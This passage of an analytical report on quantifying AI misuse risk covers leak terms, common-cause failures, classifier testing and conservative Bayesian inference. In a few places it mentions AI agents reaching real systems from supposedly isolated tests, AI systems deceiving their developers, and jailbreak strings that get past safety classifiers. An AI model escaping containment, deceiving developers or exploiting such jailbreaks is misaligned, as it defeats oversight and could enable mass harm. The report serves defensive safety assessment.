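Extra uncertainty could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when a model's estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. In their main example, Ord and colleagues raise a report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. They also apply the same argument to their own change, and find that someone who was 90% sure it was wrong would still have to raise the report's estimate to about one in ten million.

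According to Ord and colleagues, this reasoning doesn't prohibit everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so they consider *not* dropping it just as likely to be disastrous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, adds that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are far from tiny.

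At the other extreme, some estimates are so low that they convey almost nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. When an estimate is that low, practically all the remaining risk lies in the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

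### Pathways missing from the model

Analysts can allow for pathways they have not modelled by adding a *leak* term, the probability that the outcome happens without any of the modelled causes. If λ is the leak and the modelled alternatives succeed independently with probabilities $p_j$, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - \lambda)\prod_j (1 - p_j).$$

An attacker who tries the hypothetical chatbot's website, phone app and programming interface has a 3 in 100,000 chance of getting through. Adding a leak of 1 in 10,000 raises that chance to 13 in 100,000. If the developer then made all three routes ten times safer, the chance would fall only to about 10 in 100,000.

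Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero in their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, both for alternative routes and for steps that must all succeed. In the second case, a leak would represent attackers who succeed without a step that the analysts thought necessary. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important and say they left it out for simplicity. Because zero is the lowest possible value, any error this introduces makes the risk look too small.

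Adding detail to a risk model can make its omissions worse. An expert who estimates the overall chance that a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about how hackers get in, but if they estimate the chance for each listed method instead, they leave out the unlisted ones. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step when the choice of parts would add more error than the split removes.

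A developer could base a leak term on past incidents. If 2 of 20 recorded attacks fitted none of the modelled pathways, it could add about a tenth to its estimate of how often attacks occur. This only works for harms that have already happened, and it requires a list of pathways to compare the incidents with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

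### Common causes

Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands would both fail once in a million if they were independent. Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that defeat all the safeguards at once. If each fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is

$$\beta q + \big[(1-\beta)\,q\big]^2.$$

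With q at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10%, this is

$$10^{-4} + 0.0009^2 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-4}.$$

The pair therefore fails about a hundred times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. A third safeguard with the same weakness barely helps.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 2 in a million | 1 in a million |
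| 1% | 11 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 10% | 101 in a million | 100 in a million |

Two classifiers trained on the same examples can fail for the same reason, and so can safeguards run by the same organisation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a plan for dealing with new kinds of cyberattack. The developer would detect an attack within a day, revise its safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more day. These three safeguards look separate, but they may all depend on the same people, budget and research, so they could all fail together if the team is understaffed.

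The share of common-cause failures can change, though. An advisory committee to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, defended risk modelling against its critics in a letter titled *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade"*. It cited a significant decline in common-cause failures over the years as one benefit of the industry concentrating on the most important events.

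### Attackers who adapt, and abilities that tests miss

A model with a fixed number of attackers on each pathway also gives a wrong estimate of what a safeguard achieves. Suppose 90 attackers a year try jailbreaks and 10 try stolen accounts with fewer restrictions, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is one a year. If the developer cuts the success rate of jailbreaks to 0.1%, the fixed model predicts 0.19 successes a year. But if all 90 jailbreakers switch to stolen accounts, the expected number is still one. A fixed model can also overestimate risk, because it leaves out the tendency of companies that suffer more attacks to improve their defences.

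Murray and colleagues point out that an underestimate of the AI model's abilities, unlike an overlooked pathway, affects every scenario. For example, nine scenarios might contribute equally to the estimated risk, each with a 10% chance that the true risk is ten times the estimate. If the nine errors are independent, the chance that the total estimate is at least five times too low is under 1%, because when one estimate is too low, most of the others will be about right. If all nine errors have a single cause, such as testers failing to bring out what the AI model can do, there is a 10% chance that the total estimate is ten times too low. The *expected* risk is the same in both cases, so an analyst who looks only at averages would miss the difference.

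Adding more scenarios or a second scoring method would not protect against such a shared error if they all relied on the same tests. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a test task is harder than the dangerous activity it stands in for, and whether similar test methods have missed an ability before. A developer could also have a second team test the same AI model with more time and different methods. A large gap between the two teams' results would show how far the first could have been wrong.

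### Past estimates and what happened

Nuclear power offers an early test of whether analysts can judge their own uncertainty. In 1975 a group led by Norman Rasmussen completed WASH-1400, the first large study to calculate the risk of reactor accidents by combining the probabilities of many separate failures. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues later reviewed it at the regulator's request in the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Lewis, who chaired the panel, said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that it had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk. But the panel was sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

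Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and that its range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was too narrow by a factor of 13. The comparison drew on reviews by the electricity industry's own research institute, so the more reassuring finding, that the mean was too high, deserves some caution. Still, the comparison shows that analysts can overestimate a risk and be overconfident in their estimate at the same time.

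The study was more useful as a guide to how accidents happen. It found that much of the risk came from small leaks, equipment faults and human errors, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. In the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation.

The Space Shuttle is a stricter test, because NASA flew it often enough to check the estimates. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, reported that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers' rate.

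The flawed-argument calculation would have helped, but not enough. Someone who gave the managers' figure a 99% chance of being right and the engineers' figure 1% would have estimated

$$0.99 \times 10^{-5} + 0.01 \times 10^{-2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

per flight. This is eleven times the managers' estimate, but less than a hundredth of the actual rate of losses. The engineers did not have large statistical trials to draw on either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that AI analysts, who also have to rely on expert judgement, are in a similar position to them.

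In 2026, AI developers disclosed that AI agents had reached real computer systems during tests in environments that were supposed to be isolated. A risk model that counts harm only from a product's release onward leaves out this pathway. If a developer relies on isolation to justify testing an AI system with the safeguards switched off, the isolation is itself a safeguard and needs a failure rate. One configuration mistake can affect every test in the same environment, so multiplying the number of tests by a small independent chance of escape could be badly misleading.

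### Rival models, ranges, margins and layers

Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis did this for black holes. The first argument was that they would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely. And if they did lose it, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

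If the chatbot's developer had two independent arguments that its risk was low enough, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. The risk from a flawed analysis would drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million per year. But separate arguments, like safeguards, can fail for the same reason. If 10% of the flaws are shared, the risk drops only to about 1 in 100,000 per year. For a chatbot, a model of failures per request is quite different from a model of the time attackers need, but both might depend on the same guess about how many people want to cause mass deaths.

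When rival risk models produce different results, the developer can average the results, weighted by how plausible each model is, or require its classifier to meet the tolerance under every plausible model. The second rule replaces a debate about weights with one about which models are plausible enough to include, and the most pessimistic of those then determines the threshold.

A developer that distrusts single figures can state ranges. Suppose the chance of a flaw in the risk model is between 0.1% and 5%, and the risk given a flaw is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 per year. If the risk model's estimate is 1 in 10,000, the total is between 1 and 51 in 10,000. This range shows the uncertainty better than "2 in 10,000", but the developer still has to decide whether to release the chatbot. It can't release if it requires the top of the range to meet its tolerance, and it ignores the possible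 flaw if it requires only the bottom to.

A simpler option is for the developer to add a safety margin by setting the classifier's threshold ten times lower than the risk model requires. This protects against a tenfold error in N or c, but not against theft of the AI model.

Extra layers of defence can work even against unforeseen pathways, if they do not depend on how the attacker got help. Suppose better-prepared hospitals and faster vaccine production would stop nine out of ten biological attacks from causing mass casualties. They would reduce both the modelled and the unmodelled risk, so the total would fall from 2 in 10,000 to 2 in 100,000. This is a strong reason to spend some of the safety budget on defences that do not rely on the model's assumptions, although an AI developer has little control over hospitals.

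### Confidence in each claim

The flawed-argument problem also applies to safety cases. When a developer claims that the risk is below some limit, readers also need to know how far to trust the argument for that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 95% of the time.

One paper applied an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to part of a published template for arguing that an AI system cannot add to cyber risk. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It rested on seven components: the three steps of the developer's emergency plan and four assumptions connecting those steps to the evidence and to the overall claim.

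If the components are independent and all of them are necessary, the confidence in the claim is the product of the confidences in the components. To reach 95% overall, each has to satisfy

$$p^7 = 0.95, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 99.3\%.$$

A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the sum from 100%. It gives almost the same requirement, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. Barrett and colleagues say this method also assumes independence, but the sum is a valid upper limit on the total doubt however the doubts are related. The two methods differ more in an example with invented confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three steps and some doubt about the assumptions. Multiplying the confidences gave about 20% overall, while the cautious method gave zero.

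Even 95% confidence in the argument would not be enough for the chatbot. If the argument has a 5% chance of failing, and the risk would then be 1 in 100 per year, this possibility alone adds 5 in 10,000 to the annual risk, five times the tolerance. To keep that contribution to half the tolerance, the developer would need 99.5% confidence in the whole argument, or about 99.93% in each of seven components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach even 99.3%, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

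The arithmetic can also give a developer that spells out its assumptions a lower score than one that leaves them unstated, because each additional uncertain claim lowers the total. The inventors of Assurance 2.0 suggest correcting for this by hand, but that brings back the subjective judgement that the numbers were meant to constrain. They recommend using such probabilities mainly for less critical systems.

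The more useful part of the method may be the search for *defeaters*, meaning reasons why a step in the argument could be wrong. Barrett et al. propose that the safety team look for them first, then colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer said they found it partly because they were not biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

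Some doubts will remain after such a search. For instance, a developer may admit that it cannot test for unknown kinds of attack and promise to watch for them after release, but it cannot be sure that its monitoring would recognise them. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience in such cases. The developer would then argue that society can withstand the attack even if nobody foresaw it.

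### Objections to quantifying

A single risk estimate can hide a disagreement about the model. Two analysts might agree on how many criminal gangs there are, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, yet disagree about whether success attracts imitators. One might put the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million and the other at 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 200, which neither analyst believes. Whoever approves the release needs to see both estimates and the reason they differ.

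Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers and researchers have adopted the term "safety case" from safety engineering but neglect much of the practice that goes with it. Safety engineers work from the first design until the system goes out of use, identifying hazards, trying to remove them or reduce the risk, and recording what remains in a hazard log. Safety cases for frontier AI tend to concentrate on tests shortly before release. Feakins and colleagues compare this to claiming that an aircraft is safe because it did not crash in a test, without considering how engineers designed it.

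Feakins and colleagues want developers to document, for example, how they chose the training data, what each later measure added and who accepted the remaining risk. Established hazard analysis could leave fewer pathways out of the risk model, because it requires looking for hazards before calculating anything. But they do not show that it would find more of the hazards of frontier AI, and they expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly on such unpredictable systems. Their example covers only two hazards, AI systems that deceive their developers and AI systems that help with weapons of mass destruction.

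Neither objection rules out numbers. An analyst can attach probabilities to the entries in a hazard log, as with any other list, and can report a separate result for each rival model. Barrett and colleagues found reliable figures hard to obtain but thought that trying to produce them improved the safety case. The NRC's advisory committee made a similar point about reactors. Studies cover thousands of accident sequences, but a few account for most of the risk, and operators who know which ones can concentrate on them.

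Numbers also make it easier to show that a model is wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage is easier to refute than a prediction of a "significant" rise. One of their models predicts that certain criminal groups will carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI systems can solve every task in a particular hacking benchmark, and security companies should be able to see whether this happens. It will be hard to tell how much of any change is due to AI, because AI systems and criminal methods are both changing quickly. For mass-casualty attacks, there is hardly any record to check predictions against. But a critic who rejects Murray and colleagues' leak term of zero can at least put in another value and recalculate the risk.

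## How much testing shows that a failure rate is met?

The developer of the hypothetical chatbot can test its classifier by sending it dangerous requests and counting how many get through. Suppose it draws n requests at random from the operational profile, the mix that real users send, and the classifier blocks them all. If the true miss rate is p and the requests are independent, a clean result like this has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer picks n so that a classifier exactly at the threshold would have only a 5% chance of passing:

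$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The classifier has to block about 300,000 dangerous requests in a row to show that it meets the original threshold of one miss in 100,000. The stricter thresholds, which allow for uncertainty about attackers, require about 2.1 million if the developer uses the mean and 7.8 million if it uses the 95th percentile. Uncertainty about how many people want to cause harm can therefore increase the number of test requests needed by up to 26 times.

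### When the classifier misses some requests

A classifier can miss a few requests during testing and still meet the threshold, but the developer then needs to test it on more requests. The table gives the number of requests needed for 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 100,000.

| Misses in the test | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,050,000 |
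| 10 | 1,700,000 |

The shortest test often fails classifiers that meet the threshold. A classifier that misses half as often as the threshold allows has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 requests without a miss. For a 95% chance, a classifier's miss rate would have to be 58 times lower than the threshold. If the developer instead tests 1.7 million requests and allows up to ten misses, the classifier with half the allowed miss rate passes about 77% of the time.

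The developer has to choose the test plan before testing starts. Suppose it runs 300,000 requests, sees one miss and extends the test to 474,000. A classifier with a failure rate exactly at the threshold now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the developer repairs the classifier after a miss, it can't simply add new results to the earlier ones, because they come from a different classifier.

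### What 95% confidence means

The figure means that a classifier with a miss rate above the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result. It doesn't follow that a classifier with a clean result has a 95% chance of meeting the threshold.

If ten of 1,000 candidate classifiers almost never miss and the other 990 miss slightly more often than once in 100,000, the test passes the ten good ones and about 50 of the others. Only about 17% of the classifiers that pass meet the threshold.

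An assessor needs a prior to turn the test result into a probability about the classifier. If she starts by thinking every miss rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, she will be 95% sure after almost exactly the same number of requests. But that prior gives a 99% chance that the classifier misses more than 1 in 100, which hardly anyone would believe of a product a company is about to release.

### Why very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate

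In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers explained why nobody could demonstrate the failure rates that aviation demanded of its software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is then

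$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of observation. Anyone who tests for only 1,000 hours and claims a median time to failure of a million hours is relying almost entirely on what they believed before the test. By the same formula, a classifier that has blocked 300,000 requests without a miss has a 75% chance of blocking all of the next year's 100,000.

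Finding and fixing faults does not remove the need for long testing, because the frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. In one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. An engineer testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

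Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if the redundant programs can be assumed to fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without assuming independence, the chance of a failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Showing by experiment that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system.

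The chatbot's developer would run into the same problem if it tested its safeguards separately. It would need 300 requests that reach the output classifier to show that the classifier misses at most 1 in 100 of them. Only 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests gets past the input classifier and the refusal training, so the developer would have to send 300,000 requests to collect those 300.

Makers of self-driving cars face similar numbers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) discusses a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of 3/p, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night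 at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

### What has changed since

Computers have become much faster, and in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap simulation had made far longer tests feasible. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that others had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence its developer can collect.

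A classifier can be tested quickly. At 1,000 requests a second, 7.8 million take a little over two hours, and even the three billion needed for a threshold of one in a billion take about 35 days. Finding the requests is harder. If the chatbot receives 100,000 dangerous requests a year, collecting 300,000 real ones would take three years, and collecting 7.8 million would take 78. The developer will have to write most of the requests or have another AI model generate them, and these may not resemble what users send.

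Littlewood and Strigini argue that once computing time is cheap, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. If an automatic grader detects only a share d of the classifier's misses, a test of n requests with no detected misses supports a limit of 3/(nd) instead of 3/n. A grader that detects only half the misses, whatever their kind, therefore doubles the number of requests needed. If the grader never detects one kind of miss, the test gives no information about that kind, however long it runs.

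According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety integrity level, but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors can also respond to these limits by using what they knew before the test, but ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which few of them can justify.

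In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor only has to make one statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the miss rate is at most one in a million". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to self-driving cars, where assessors have to allow for occasional failures.

Let q be the prior confidence that the miss rate is at most e, and let the target p be larger than e. For any possible miss rate x, the chance of n blocked requests in a row is (1 − x)ⁿ. After a clean test, the confidence that the target is met is

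$$C = \frac{G}{G + B}.$$

G is the prior probability of all miss rates up to p, each multiplied by its chance of producing the clean result. B is the same for all miss rates above p. The least favourable prior makes G as small and B as large as possible:

1. The probability q has to lie between 0 and e. It adds least to G if all of it sits at e, because in that range e is the miss rate least likely to produce a clean test.
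2. The remaining 1 − q has to lie above e. Whatever part of it lay between e and p would add to G, so all of it goes above p.
3. Above p, it adds most to B if it sits just above p, because a classifier that barely misses the target is more likely to pass than one that misses it by a lot.

The least favourable prior therefore consists of two points, and the confidence is at least

$$C = \frac{q(1-e)^n}{q(1-e)^n + (1-q)(1-p)^n}.$$

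Nobody has to believe that the miss rate is one of exactly two values. But the assessor's statement doesn't rule it out, so any higher confidence would rest on something she has not justified. Solving for n gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-e}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}\right).$$

With a threshold of 1 in 100,000 and e at 1 in a million, 95% confidence takes about 83,000 requests without a failure if q is 0.9, and about 327,000 if q is 0.5. The table compares this method with the classical test for all three thresholds, with e always a tenth of the threshold.

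| Threshold | Classical test | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 83,000 | 327,000 | 571,000 |
| 1 in 710,000 | 2.1 million | 590,000 | 2.3 million | 4.1 million |
| 1 in 2.6 million | 7.8 million | 2.2 million | 8.5 million | 15 million |

The method shortens the test only if q is above about 56%. For cars, too, prior confidence determines whether the method shortens the test. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a fatality, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

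The belief also has to be about a miss rate lower than the target. Suppose the target is 1 in 100,000, and the assessor is 90% sure that the miss rate is no higher than that but can say nothing more. No clean test will raise her guaranteed confidence above 90%, because a miss rate just above the target would produce almost the same test results as one exactly at it.

A single miss can add more requests to the test than the prior belief had removed. To account for a miss, the assessor also has to state the lowest miss rate she considers possible. Without that limit, the classifier might meet the target only by never missing, and a single miss would then show that it fails the target. Suppose she is 90% sure that the miss rate is at most one in a million and rules out anything below one in 100 million. She needs 83,000 requests if there are no misses. After one miss she needs about 766,000,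 which is more than the 474,000 that the classical test requires after one miss.

The least favourable prior also depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands without a failure. For the assessor with q at 0.9, a classifier that has blocked 83,000 requests has at least an 88% chance of blocking the next 100,000. The prior that produces this minimum places the pessimistic point slightly *below* the target. An assessor who used one cautious-looking prior for every claim could therefore be too optimistic about some of them.

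### Where prior confidence could come from

For a nuclear shutdown system or a car, engineers may be able to justify a high q. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting with the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. The assessor then lowers that figure somewhat, in case the data are unreliable, and can raise it if the system performs well in simulation. Many cars also have a simple backup that only has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The backup may not need machine learning, in which case engineers can check it by conventional methods.

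A language model has no obvious equivalent. A developer could add a simple program that blocks every request containing the name of a listed pathogen, and could prove that it does so. But an attacker only has to avoid the names, so the proof is little evidence of the miss rate on disguised requests.

The developer could point to its record instead. If the same method had already produced ten classifiers with miss rates below one in a million, and the assessor knew nothing else, a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use would put the chance of an eleventh success at

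$$\frac{10+1}{10+2} \approx 92\%.$$

That would be enough for a q of 0.9. However, it takes about three million clean requests to show with 95% confidence that one past classifier was that good, so the whole record would take about thirty million. The new classifier would also have to resemble the old ones, but both models and jailbreaks change within months.

Red-team results could support some prior confidence, but a few hundred failed attacks are weak evidence that the failure rate is as low as one in a million. If the developer uses these results to justify q, it also can't count them as part of the test.

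For now, a q of 0.9 would be very hard to defend for a language model's safeguard, and a q of 0.5 requires no less testing than the classical test. But a reviewer can still use the formula. If a developer claims 95% confidence after 83,000 requests, the reviewer can work out that the developer must have been about 90% sure before testing that the classifier was much better than required, and can ask why. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have applied a related approach to language models, using a range of priors instead of one.

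### Tests that resemble one another

The calculations so far assume that each request is an independent draw. A developer that needs 300,000 dangerous requests may write 3,000 and have a language model produce 100 variants of each. If the classifier blocks one variant, it will probably block most of the others, so 100 variants provide less information than 100 independent requests.

A rough model shows how much less. Suppose a small share g of prompts is weak, and the classifier misses a fraction w of the variants of a weak prompt and none of the others. The overall miss rate is gw. The chance that 3,000 prompts with 100 variants each produce no miss is

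$$\Big[1 - g\big(1-(1-w)^{100}\big)\Big]^{3000}.$$

Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean test.

| Variants missed for a weak prompt | Miss rate the test can rule out | Equivalent number of independent requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% | above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1% | above 1 in 63,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.1% | above 1 in 95,000 | 286,000 |

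If the classifier's weaknesses depend on a request's subject rather than its wording, the top row applies, and the developer's 300,000 requests support a limit a hundred times weaker than it needs. The developer can't tell from a test without misses which row applies, so the cautious choice is to count prompts and ignore the variants.

An assessor can also build the doubt about independence into the inference itself. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, did this with a model in which the chance of a failure can depend on whether the previous run failed. The assessor states how likely she thinks it is that successes and failures come in runs. Call this doubt φ. In the least favourable case, the classifier is slightly worse than the target *and* the test results are perfectly correlated, perhaps because all the test requests happen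 to be easy. A clean test then has probability 1 − p whatever its length, so more requests do nothing to rule this case out. The guaranteed confidence is

$$C = \frac{q(1-e)^n}{q(1-e)^n + \varphi(1-p) + (1-q-\varphi)(1-p)^n}.$$

With q at 0.9, e at one in a million, a target of 1 in 100,000 and a doubt of only 1%, the confidence changes as follows:

| Requests blocked in a row | Guaranteed confidence |
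|---|---|
| 83,000 | 94% |
| 400,000 | 98% |
| 3 million | 82% |
| 5 million | 38% |

At first, results with no misses are reassuring. But a classifier that misses one request in a million should have missed about five by the end of the longest test. If it has missed none, the assessor has to seriously consider that the test may be faulty. For example, Salako and Zhao point out that the grader might be failing to notice misses. One or two misses would help in the long run, because they would show that the test can produce them.

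A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken what they show about the failure rate. In one example, software handles 100,000 tests without failing. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, she can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. A 0.35% doubt about their independence raises that limit to 1 in 10.

The confidence doesn't eventually collapse if the software might be entirely free of faults, since such software would also pass every test. That may be reasonable to believe about a very simple reactor shutdown system, but not about a classifier that learned from examples. A developer that sees no failures in a long test therefore has to check the test itself, for instance by planting requests it knows the classifier will miss and seeing whether the grader reports them.

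### Weighting results by the operational profile

Variants of a prompt are more useful for measuring how often the classifier fails on inputs close to that prompt. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) combine such local measurements into an overall failure rate. They take small regions of inputs that should all get the same label, such as slightly altered versions of one image, and estimate the proportion that the system gets wrong in each region. They then weight each estimate by how often inputs in real use fall into that region and add up the results, just as the probability of failure on demand is a weighted sum over kinds of request.

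Unlike tests that search for as many errors as possible, this method weights each error by how likely it is to occur in real use. A search may turn up thousands of misclassified images that no camera will ever record, and the weighting gives most of them almost no influence on the result.

A developer can use the weights to test more heavily where it expects trouble. Suppose half of its 300,000 test requests are disguised, although only 1% of real ones are. The classifier misses 30 of the 150,000 disguised requests and none of the plain ones. The raw miss rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times the threshold. The weighted estimate is

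$$0.01 \times \frac{30}{150{,}000} + 0.99 \times 0 = 2 \times 10^{-6},$$

which is well below it. But if disguised requests are really 10% of the total, the estimate is 2 in 100,000, and the classifier fails. The plain requests are also a problem even though the classifier missed none of them. A clean test of 150,000 only rules out miss rates above 2 in 100,000, and plain requests are 99% of real ones. The developer would have to test more of them before it could claim to meet the threshold with 95% confidence.

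Dong and colleagues tested their method on standard image datasets, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. Applying it to language would be difficult. Altering a few pixels doesn't change what an image shows, but changing one word can make a harmless question dangerous, so it is harder to define a region in which every request should get the same label.

### Missing detail in the failure records

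An assessor who relies on records of past use may know how many failures occurred but not what kind they were. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad calculated how much this matters for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can fail by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre or by intervening when there is no danger. They applied conservative Bayesian inference to invented scenarios, not records from real cars.

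The assessor starts 90% confident that the two kinds of failure together occur in fewer than about one in nine billion decisions. She believes that neither kind can be rarer than one in a million billion. She wants to be 95% confident in some weaker limit. As long as the monitor doesn't fail, she needs to observe the same number of decisions to reach that confidence whether or not the records would have distinguished the two kinds of failure.

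Salako and Muhammad asked how many further decisions without a failure would restore the confidence lost after one failure. In a case where the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before failing, an assessor who knew the kind of failure needed about 10 trillion more. An assessor who knew only that a failure had occurred needed about a thousandth as many.

Less information therefore led to a more optimistic conclusion, although both assessors used the most pessimistic prior compatible with their beliefs. This is because the better-informed assessor has to consider that a monitor that meets the target might almost never make this particular kind of mistake, in which case one such mistake is strong evidence that the monitor doesn't meet the target. The other assessor can't reason this way because she doesn't know which kind of mistake occurred. If the better-informed assessor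 states a minimum only for the two kinds together, one of them might be impossible in a good monitor, and no number of later successes would then restore her guaranteed confidence.

If the records are incomplete, a cautious assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest resulting confidence. To avoid this problem, a chatbot developer should record harmless requests that the classifier blocked separately from dangerous requests that it let through, instead of logging both as "classifier error". Salako and Muhammad assume that the recorded labels are correct, which is doubtful for a chatbot if reviewers disagree about which requests were dangerous.

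### Random testing and attackers

Random testing measures how often a classifier fails on the requests that people currently send, but an attacker can send other kinds. Suppose a certain string of nonsense words gets any dangerous request past the classifier, and only one in 100 million ordinary dangerous requests contains it. A random test of 7.8 million requests would have about a 7.5% chance of including the string, so the classifier would probably pass the strictest of the three thresholds. If someone then found the string and posted it online, the classifier would miss every dangerous request that used it.

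A larger random test would not solve this, because the attacker's chance of finding the string depends little on how often it occurs by accident. He may be able to work it out from the classifier's responses or from what worked on a similar model. An attacker also changes the environment on purpose, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a reliability measured in one environment can't be carried over to another, since nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is for software.

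Red teams search for such failures directly, but the share of their requests that get through doesn't measure the miss rate in ordinary use either, because they concentrate on the requests most likely to work. If they find nothing, people with more skill, more time or different methods might still find failures.

The rule of 3/n can still help if the developer counts attackers instead of requests. Suppose it recruits 59 people at random from a group that resembles real attackers, gives each the time and money a real one would have, and none of them gets past the safeguards. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such attackers would succeed. With 300 people, the limit is 1%. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 would succeed, it would need 300,000 people.

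Even then, the recruits have to work separately, unlike real attackers. If one in 1,000 people would find a universal jailbreak, a test with 300 recruits has a 74% chance of finding none. But if 10,000 people try after release, about ten would find one, and any of them could share it with the rest in a single post.

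## Can rare failures of language models be estimated from small samples?

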